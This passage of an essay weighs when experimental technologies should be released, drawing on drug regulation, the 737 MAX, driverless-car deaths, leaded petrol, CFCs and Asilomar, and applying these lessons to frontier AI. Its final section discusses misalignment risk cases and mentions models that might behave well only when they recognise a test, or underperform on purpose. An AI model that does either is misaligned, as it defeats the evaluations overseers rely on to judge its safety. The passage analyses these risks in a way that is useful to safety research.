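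Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, finds two problems with asking a group for informed consent to a new technology. If the group must be unanimous, one person can veto a technology that would benefit millions, and if a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented. The group may also lack the information it needs to consent. The developers themselves may not know what kinds of harm are possible, whereas a patient in a drug trial can usually find out.

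Van de Poel took three codes of research ethics, including the Nuremberg Code that followed the Nazi experiments, and adapted their rules to technology. The resulting 16 conditions fall under four principles.

- Avoiding harm: developers first use every other reasonable way to learn about the risks. They then start small, contain the risks, monitor the results, and remain able and willing to change course or stop. They also avoid making society dependent on the technology or less able to cope with surprises.
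- Doing good: people can reasonably expect some social benefit, and it is clear who is responsible for what.
- Respecting autonomy: the people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- Justice: vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or gain particularly from it. Hazards and benefits fall fairly, and developers compensate for any harm they cannot reverse.

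Approval by a legitimate body replaces individual consent, and van de Poel relies on the other conditions to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit. He calls his list of conditions a first attempt. It gives no way to weigh one condition against another, and a developer can argue about what is "reasonable". Still, it is specific enough to apply to real cases.

### What changed after Elixir Sulfanilamide

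Medicine adopted such rules after disasters of its own. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid, so its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of its "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but not its toxicity. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

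American law did not require safety tests for new drugs. The government could seize the medicine only because it was labeled an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Inspectors recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons the company had made, so about six gallons had caused all the harm.

A cheap test on animals would have revealed the poison without any need for human subjects. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. It tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Companies then also had to show that a drug worked, and researchers generally had to obtain trial subjects' consent.

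A new drug now usually goes to a few dozen volunteers first, then to a few hundred patients, and then to as many as several thousand. At each stage, researchers decide whether the results justify exposing more people. The participants know they are in a trial and can leave it, and in large trials an independent committee can recommend stopping.

Drug companies learn about rare side effects by selling the drug. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, it could still affect up to about 1 in 1,000 people, by the rule of three. Around 10,000 infants received RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, before American regulators approved it in 1998. Within a year doctors had linked it to a dangerous bowel obstruction in about 1 in 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The makers of the next two vaccines against the virus each ran trials with more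 than 60,000 infants.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX seemed to have the advantages that Concorde lacked. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), it was the 12th model derived from the 737, an airliner in service since the 1960s. But Boeing had given it larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high, and had added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions.

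MCAS judged the aircraft's angle from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. Barkett and colleagues report that Boeing first meant the software to act only in rare situations and expanded its authority during development. The final version could move the tail about four times as far as the original design allowed, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but can never define exactly what counts as light. Boeing's long record with the 737 was evidence about aircraft without this software.

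Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS malfunction within about four seconds, but it did not mention MCAS in their manuals. The House Transportation Committee recounts in its final report that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Someone inside the company had therefore seen that Boeing was claiming more than its evidence supported.

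On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. The FAA issued a directive on 7 November telling pilots how to respond and, FlightGlobal reports, finished a risk analysis on 3 December. The analysis predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years in an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the software, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people, and the FAA then grounded the fleet.

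The forecast of 15 accidents covered decades of flying by a very large fleet, so it was not an obvious reason to ground the aircraft at once. It works out at about one crash in 14,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service that winter, so the FAA could expect them to crash less than once in 35 years, or perhaps once in 18 years if the fleet took decades to grow to full size. On those figures, the chance of a crash in the 97 days before the Ethiopian accident was about 1 percent. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, which is not dramatically better than 15.

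The forecast's weakness was an assumption about pilots. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds. If the analysts multiplied the chance of a sensor fault by the chance that a crew would fail to cope, the forecast was proportional to that assumed 1 percent failure rate. At a failure rate of 50 percent, the forecast would have been fifty times higher, at about 770 accidents, and that winter's small fleet could have expected one roughly every eight months.

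There was already some evidence against the assumption. Two Lion Air crews had faced the fault on the same aircraft, one day apart. The first landed safely with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the second crashed.

Aerospace America reports that the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying, saying that the agency had believed its directive was enough. His defense has some merit, because the Lion Air crews had not known that MCAS existed and later crews did. But the Ethiopian pilots cut off the electric motor that MCAS was using, as the directive instructed, and then could not raise the nose by hand.

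The FAA met van de Poel's condition of monitoring the results, but it was not willing enough to stop. The failure to inform people was worse. The forecast became public only at a congressional hearing in December 2019, so nobody who boarded a 737 MAX the previous winter could take it into account. Passengers normally accept the risk of flying without asking for figures because they trust a regulator to have asked for them. Here the regulator's figure rested on an untested guess about the pilots.

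### Two driverless cars

Unlike passengers who choose to fly, Elaine Herzberg did not choose to take part in a test. She was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car hit and killed her. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous path, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent false alarms.

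Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the crew in each test car from two people to one. The operator in this car was supposed to watch the road but was looking at a phone. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

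Uber could have learned nearly all the useful lessons of this crash without Herzberg's death. Engineers can test on a closed track whether software recognises a person pushing a bicycle, and simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, suggested that the car's built-in braking system would usually have prevented the collision. Uber therefore failed to use other reasonable ways of learning or to contain the risk. Herzberg could have withdrawn from the experiment only by staying away from public roads.

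The other case, in San Francisco, is less one-sided. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the event as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries.

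Hardly anyone would have thought to test for this sequence, so the dragging comes closer than Herzberg's death to a failure that could be discovered only in real use. But there had been signs that Cruise's software handled unusual situations badly. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, describes some in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Cruise's cars had driven into active firefighting scenes. In March 2023 one ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software estimated the position of the rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, instead of using the correct position from a laser sensor.

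In August 2023 a state commission had allowed Cruise to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of city officials. This approval satisfies van de Poel's condition about a legitimate body, but the people who shared the streets with the cars had little influence on the decision. After the accident, Cruise damaged the monitoring on which everything else depends. It failed to tell regulators plainly that the car had dragged the woman, and later admitted to submitting a false report. If a company hides what went wrong, others may never learn from the harm to the victim.

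### The case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that critics of new technology pay too little attention to the dangers people already live with. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. Requiring a guarantee against error before any trial also prevents the trials that would have removed older and larger dangers.

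Wildavsky compared this to jogging. A person is more likely to have a heart attack while running than while sitting down, but regular runners have fewer heart attacks overall, so someone who avoided every dangerous moment would end up in more danger. He also thought that trying to prevent every imaginable hazard uses up money and attention that people need when something unexpected happens. But he thought people should prevent a danger when they know what it is and how to prevent it, a standard that would have ruled out Elixir Sulfanilamide.

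The RotaShield case supports his argument. When the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999, rotavirus was killing over 400,000 young children a year, nearly all of them in poor countries, and replacements did not arrive until 2006. A bowel obstruction in one infant in 10,000 is a serious harm where few children die of the virus, but where one child in a few hundred dies of it, refusing the vaccine is far more dangerous than giving it. The withdrawal very probably led to more deaths than the vaccine would have caused, though the number is uncertain because poor countries might not have been able to afford the vaccine.

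Nidhi Kalra, who had co-written the earlier RAND study of test mileage, and David Groves made a similar case for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Across 500 scenarios that varied factors such as how fast the cars spread and improved, early release nearly always saved more lives in the short term and always did in the long term. In many scenarios the difference exceeded half a million lives.

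A simplified example shows where such large savings come from. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and driverless cars take over another 5 percent of traffic each year after their release. Suppose also that the technology improves steadily over ten years, from 10 percent safer than human drivers to 90 percent safer, whether or not the cars have been released. Releasing them immediately saves only 200 lives in the first year, but about 64,000 over the ten years. Waiting until the end of that period also delays adoption by ten years, which leads to another 261,000 deaths before adoption catches up.

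About four-fifths of the loss in this example therefore comes from slower adoption. Most of that loss would disappear if people adopted obviously safer cars much faster than barely safer ones. On the other hand, if the cars were at first 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause 200 extra deaths in the first year, when few of them were on the road. Early release would still save lives in the long run, provided that somebody noticed the problem and the cars kept improving.

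According to Kalra's earlier study, no company could drive far enough before release to confirm from deaths alone that its car was 10 percent safer than human drivers. Injury records are more practical. Waymo's would easily show a 10 percent improvement, but Uber had no such record in 2018.

A serious accident can also set a technology back. Uber suspended its tests after Herzberg's death and sold its self-driving division in 2020. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the San Francisco accident, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis the following year. A forecast that cars released early will keep spreading and improving may therefore be too optimistic if careless companies release them.

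### A gift that costs lives

Suppose that early release really does save lives overall. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to put a related question to his students, in a passage from 1985 that Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints. An evil deity offers society any gift it likes, except one that saves lives. In return he will choose a thousand young people at random each year, and they will die horribly. Almost all the students refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which he said was killing 55,000 Americans a year. (That figure fits the early 1970s better. By 1985 the number was about 44,000.)

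The number of deaths the deity demands is fixed, whereas people can reduce road deaths with seat belts and better roads. Drivers also accept some of the risk in exchange for the benefit, but not everyone killed by a car has done so. Of the 39,254 people who died on American roads in 2024, 7,080 were on foot (Wittasek, 2026, *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*). Societies accept technologies that kill people who never agreed to the risk, so lack of consent alone cannot be enough to condemn a new one.

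Calabresi said that he would later drop the rule against gifts that save lives. A driverless car that is safer than a human driver is such a gift. If it lowers the risk for every person on the road, each of them has good reason to accept it before anyone knows who will die. Waiting also leaves pedestrians exposed to the risk from human drivers, which nobody asked them to consent to.

But a technology that saves lives overall can still leave some people worse off. Suppose that 33,000 people die in vehicles each year and 7,000 on foot, and that a new kind of car cuts deaths in vehicles by 20 percent but raises deaths on foot by 10 percent. It saves 5,900 lives a year overall, yet 700 more pedestrians die. People who mostly walk could reasonably object, and the overall saving does not answer their objection. They could fairly demand changes to the car, or at least compensation, before accepting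 it.

A net saving of lives does not excuse harm that the developer could easily have avoided. Driverless cars may eventually save hundreds of thousands of lives, but achieving that did not require Uber to switch off a working emergency brake.

Since 1996, American regulations have allowed researchers to test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, such as those unconscious after a cardiac arrest. The existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients must stand to benefit directly. The researchers must also consult the community where they will run the trial, announce it publicly beforehand, publish the results and have an independent committee monitor the data. A city that hosts driverless cars could ask for much the same. Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to them in 2015 with an executive order that did not require community consultation.

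## Restricting early or waiting for evidence

When a city consults its residents about a new technology, they can't object to a danger that nobody has thought of. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that such ignorance is normal while a technology is new.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes Collingridge's central argument that while people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

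Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the smog. Now that everyone can see the smog, changing cars means also changing the many other things that have come to depend on them.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he looked for ways to keep technologies changeable. He advised choosing options whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. A country with many small power stations, for example, can abandon a bad design more easily than one that depends on a few huge ones. He admitted that this flexibility usually costs more.

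Croy objects that this remedy needs the forecasts that Collingridge had given up on, because how much to spend on flexibility depends on how serious the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have set a sensible budget for monitoring the air. Croy prefers a more modest rule, that developers should include some easily corrected options among those they pursue. He also thinks most technologies are at least partly predictable. People in 1990, for example, could forecast the effects of switching to electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars.

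Croy is right about the budget. But manufacturers can identify some of what would make a mistake hard to correct before anyone knows what the mistake is. They can often tell whether they could recover a product after selling it, how long it will last in soil or air, and roughly how many people will soon be exposed to it.

### Slow harms and lasting ones

Whether it is safe to wait for evidence depends largely on how soon a harm appears and whether it stops when people stop using the product. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within weeks, while most of the stock was still recoverable, so inspectors could prevent more deaths.

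Waiting is much more dangerous if the harm is slow to appear. Suppose a product starts with 1,000 users, the number doubles every year, and the harm takes ten years to appear. When the first users fall ill, about a million people are using the product. Until then the product has a perfect safety record, however dangerous it is. The rule of three doesn't help, because it assumes that observers would have noticed any failure.

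Asbestos followed roughly this course. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories published in 2001, quotes a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. Britain decided to ban the last common type a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there. By one forecast, past exposure would cause at least 250,000 more asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years.

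Some substances also stay in the environment after people stop using them. Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) both did harm slowly and left lasting pollution. Teams under the same chemist, Thomas Midgley of General Motors, developed them.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Midgley's team found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. When the service asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average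 street would have too little lead to detect. The petrol went on sale in February 1923.

That exchange alone nearly proves hubris, because it contains a dated warning, a confident claim and a written admission that nobody had tested it.

By the end of October 1924, tetraethyl lead had killed about a dozen of the workers who made it, and others had gone violently insane. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes a press conference at which Midgley poured a liquid over his hands and held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute to show that it was safe. This could show at most that a brief exposure did no immediate harm, but doctors were worried about small doses over many years.

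In May 1925 the Public Health Service held a conference on leaded petrol. An Ohio health official, who was also a paid consultant to the manufacturer, argued that 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisonings. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated.

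The committee had about seven months and relied on a study of 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. Even if all 252 had been exposed and none had become ill, the study would have ruled out only a poisoning rate above 1.2 percent, by the rule of three, and only for harm that appears quickly. The study included no children, though doctors already knew that lead paint poisoned them. One committee member made a "very tentative" estimate that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air. In 1977 the air in Philadelphia contained at least 65 times that amount, though some of the lead may have come from other sources.

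The committee was fairly honest about these limits. It warned that longer exposure might produce chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The government did not continue it, and for about forty years the industry paid for nearly all the research. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it called "entirely safe". The worst overreach was treating a short, heavily qualified study as proof of safety.

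Some of the industry's claims were closer to fraud. In April 1925 Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available to prevent knocking. Alcohol also prevents it, and he had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend containing 30 percent alcohol. Other countries were already using such blends. He may have meant that lead was the only affordable option, though he did not say so. He had put the cost of making alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while treating a gallon of gasoline with lead cost about a cent.

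Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's most prominent scientist, found lead even in farmers in a remote part of Mexico and argued that its presence in the body was natural. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had needed very clean samples to calculate the age of the Earth, showed that pollution had contaminated practically everyone, which meant Kehoe had been comparing exposed people with other exposed people. In 1979 Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower IQs.

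By then the United States had begun to remove lead from petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new pollution rules. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, and the last country to ban it, Algeria, did so in 2021, according to Our World in Data. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. The rise in blood lead was therefore fairly reversible, but the harm to children's brains is mostly permanent, and much of the lead is still in the soil.

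Croy's summary includes leaded petrol among the problems that nobody could have anticipated in 1908, but several experts had anticipated it by 1925, when the product was two years old and its manufacturer had stopped selling it. The government knew enough to act and could have done so cheaply, so the Collingridge dilemma does not excuse the decision to resume sales.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

CFCs fit the dilemma much better. Around 1930 General Motors wanted a safer refrigerant because existing ones, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, which Midgley demonstrated by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. Like his earlier demonstration with lead, this one tested only for immediate harm, but this time nobody had warned of any other kind.

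The danger came from the same stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

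Nobody in 1930 knew of this reaction or could measure traces of CFCs in the open air. James Lovelock, who invented a detector sensitive enough to find them, wrote in 1973 that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard", according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*. A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. The chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, called their theory "a science fiction tale", according to History of Information's *Rowland & Molina Suggest that CFCs Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

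Introducing CFCs was an honest error, but DuPont overreached when it dismissed the warning about ozone, because it had no evidence that the theory was false. The United States acted before the theory was proved, banning CFCs from most aerosols in the late 1970s. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve emissions by 1999, and in 1992 they moved to end production by 1996, according to Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*.

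| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 1923 | About 1930 |
| First serious warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| Major independent evidence of harm | 1965–1979 | 1985 |
| Withdrawn in the United States | 1986 | 1996 |
| Years from warning to withdrawal | 64 | 22 |

In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Joe Farman, one of the scientists who discovered the ozone hole, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, argued that if the industry had used bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, the damage might have been catastrophic before anyone understood it. Even with chlorine, scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until the 2060s.

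Following Collingridge's advice could have reduced the damage from CFCs even if nobody foresaw it. Chemists in 1930 knew that CFCs were very stable, and it was obvious that nobody would ever recover the gas from a spray can once it was released. A refrigerator, by contrast, keeps its CFCs sealed in for years. A cautious manufacturer could have sold refrigerators but waited to sell aerosols until somebody had found out where the gas went. This would have been an expensive precaution if the gas had turned out to be harmless, as many stable gases are.

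### Counting the false alarms

*Late lessons from early warnings* contains 14 histories like these. Its editors selected well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood and on which governments had acted too late. Many contributors had taken part in the events, including Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs. The collection is good evidence of how officials lose or ignore warnings, but it can't show how often warnings are correct, because the editors included only correct ones.

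The editors also looked for cases in which governments had restricted something harmless. They asked industry representatives for examples but received none they considered suitable. In the second volume, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* identified 88 alleged false alarms through a literature search and interviews with experts. It accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist.

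| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Science still undecided | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| No regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were all American. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize to guard against a blight, which did less damage than officials feared. In 1976 it began a campaign to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. From 1977 it required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. For about twenty years, regulators also approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food.

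Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. Their review weakens the case made by critics of regulation, who presumably chose their best examples of false alarms and still included 28 real dangers, among them the destruction of the ozone layer. But the critics' examples are not a representative sample of regulations, so they can't show how often early restrictions are mistaken. To measure that, researchers would have to follow every early restriction from some period.

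The strict definition also keeps the count low. If every undecided case had involved regulation and later proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four. Many of these cases may stay undecided, because it is hard to show that something does no harm, especially after a ban has ended its use. A very costly rule against a tiny but real risk doesn't count as a false alarm. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which led British parents to refuse it, doesn't count either, because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

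Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch unnecessary restrictions quickly. This was true of swine flu, but the warning on saccharin lasted until 2000, so restrictions can become entrenched too.

### The precautionary principle

Acting before there is proof of harm is usually called the precautionary principle, which German policymakers developed in the 1970s. The 1992 Rio Declaration states a weak form of it, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A strong form forbids an activity until somebody has shown that it is safe. Henderson took this position on leaded petrol in the 1920s, when he said that nobody should introduce it generally without "absolute proof" that it posed no danger to the public.

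The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting, because both carry risks. Regulators applying it in 1930 would have kept CFCs off the market, but they would also have had to ban the poisonous gases that CFCs replaced. Sunstein thinks people miss this contradiction because they notice some dangers, often the new ones, and overlook the rest.

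In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one of them. It resembled the strain that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford chose to "gamble on the side of caution" by trying to vaccinate everyone, and about 40 million Americans received the vaccine. Officials stopped the programme in December after linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease. Vaccinating everyone had seemed cautious to people worried about the flu, but one adviser who worried about injecting 200 million people had proposed stockpiling the vaccine until the flu spread.

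Defenders of the principle can retreat to its weak form, which Sunstein accepts as sensible. But the weak form only rules out a bad excuse for delay and doesn't set a standard for how much evidence is enough. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a requirement of consistency. People must judge a precaution by the same standard of evidence they use to judge an activity too dangerous, and reject the precaution if it fails. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would reserve the strongest caution for decisions in which nobody can estimate the probabilities, one option could be disastrous, and people would lose little by choosing a safer one.

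These replies work well for leaded petrol, since alcohol blends could have prevented knocking without poisoning anyone, though perhaps at a higher price. They don't settle the swine flu decision, because both options could have killed people, so it is better to compare the expected deaths. The vaccine caused at most about one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, and about 6 percent of the early cases were fatal, so vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 110 deaths. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic, vaccinating everyone would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 1 in 150.

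Ford's advisers didn't have the figures for Guillain-Barré syndrome, but they had good reason to think the chance of a pandemic was higher than that. Stockpiling the vaccine would have been easier to correct, and might still have been better if officials could have distributed it fast enough. They doubted it, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks.

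### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to give a bacterium DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Relatives of the bacterium live in the human gut, and colleagues worried that it might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to suspend DNA-joining experiments involving tumour viruses, toxin genes or genes for antibiotic resistance.

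About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter precautions for experiments suspected of being more dangerous. These precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and began to relax them substantially within three years.

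No known epidemic has come from this research, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause a mistake. But the absence of an accident does not show whether the precautions were necessary or whether they worked. When Berg and the others called for the pause, nobody had tested whether bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA could infect an animal. Researchers later tested this in mice, using a virus that causes tumours in them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself, which was a good reason to relax the rules.

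Berg argued that the conference also won public trust, which let the research continue. Other critics thought it was too narrow. The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Scientists also largely judged the risks of their own work, although people living near the laboratories would share those risks.

The pause was unusually easy to reverse. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, no industry yet depended on them, and the moratorium lasted about seven months. The rules that followed hindered research more. In 1978 a Harvard team had to go to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to grow the human insulin gene in bacteria, and the experiment failed. A rival group working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead, a method the rules barely restricted, and produced human insulin that year.

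## Whether the comparison holds for artificial intelligence

A pause in AI development would be much harder to arrange than the one before Asilomar, because more than a billion people already use AI and the companies that build it compete hard for users. Critics accuse these companies of repeating the mistakes behind the *Titan*, the Comet and the Therac-25.

1. Nobody has measured the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time.
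2. The tests that exist today cannot measure it.
3. The harm could be very large.
4. Developers release the models anyway.

They conclude that AI developers are guilty of the same hubris.

### What developers have measured

AI companies keep records of how people use their models, so they can measure how often some problems occur. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users a week, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's newest model at the time behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

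These figures count conversations and replies rather than people harmed. Waymo can compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets, but OpenAI published no such comparison for the 1.2 million users, some of whom its model may have helped. The rate of harm counts as "not yet measured" because researchers could measure it by following a sample of willing users.

Developers cannot count catastrophes that have not happened, so they estimate the risk by argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One of the dangers it covers is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day.

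A central claim in Anthropic's case is that undiscovered, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. Two of them support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but, as with the two pumps, only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, its test results would be unreliable, and if earlier models did the same, much of the experience with them would be unreliable too.

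METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as its best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

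The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

A machine's limited ability is a good reason to think it safe. We don't need to study a lawnmower's software to know that it can't destroy a city. But this reason no longer holds once a machine outgrows those limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

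The absence of a catastrophe so far adds little evidence of safety. If companies had released 60 frontier models without one, the rule of three would put the chance of a catastrophe below about 5 percent per model, and that limit would apply to the next model only if it resembled the other 60.

### Whether tests could measure more

Tests of what a model can do are more reliable than tests of what it will do when left to itself. If a model cannot complete a task even with all the help skilled testers can give, it probably cannot complete the task in secret either, unless it is deliberately underperforming. Anthropic therefore begins its argument by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

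The case for safety depends on the models' limited ability, but tests are becoming less able to show where the limits are. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company's best tests of whether a model can automate AI research have "saturated", meaning that models now do so well on them that the scores no longer show how much further their ability extends. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days after that review appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

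Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, evaluation awareness (a model's ability to detect that it is being tested), which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case. It also lists the possibility that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, which a test of today's model cannot rule out for the next one.

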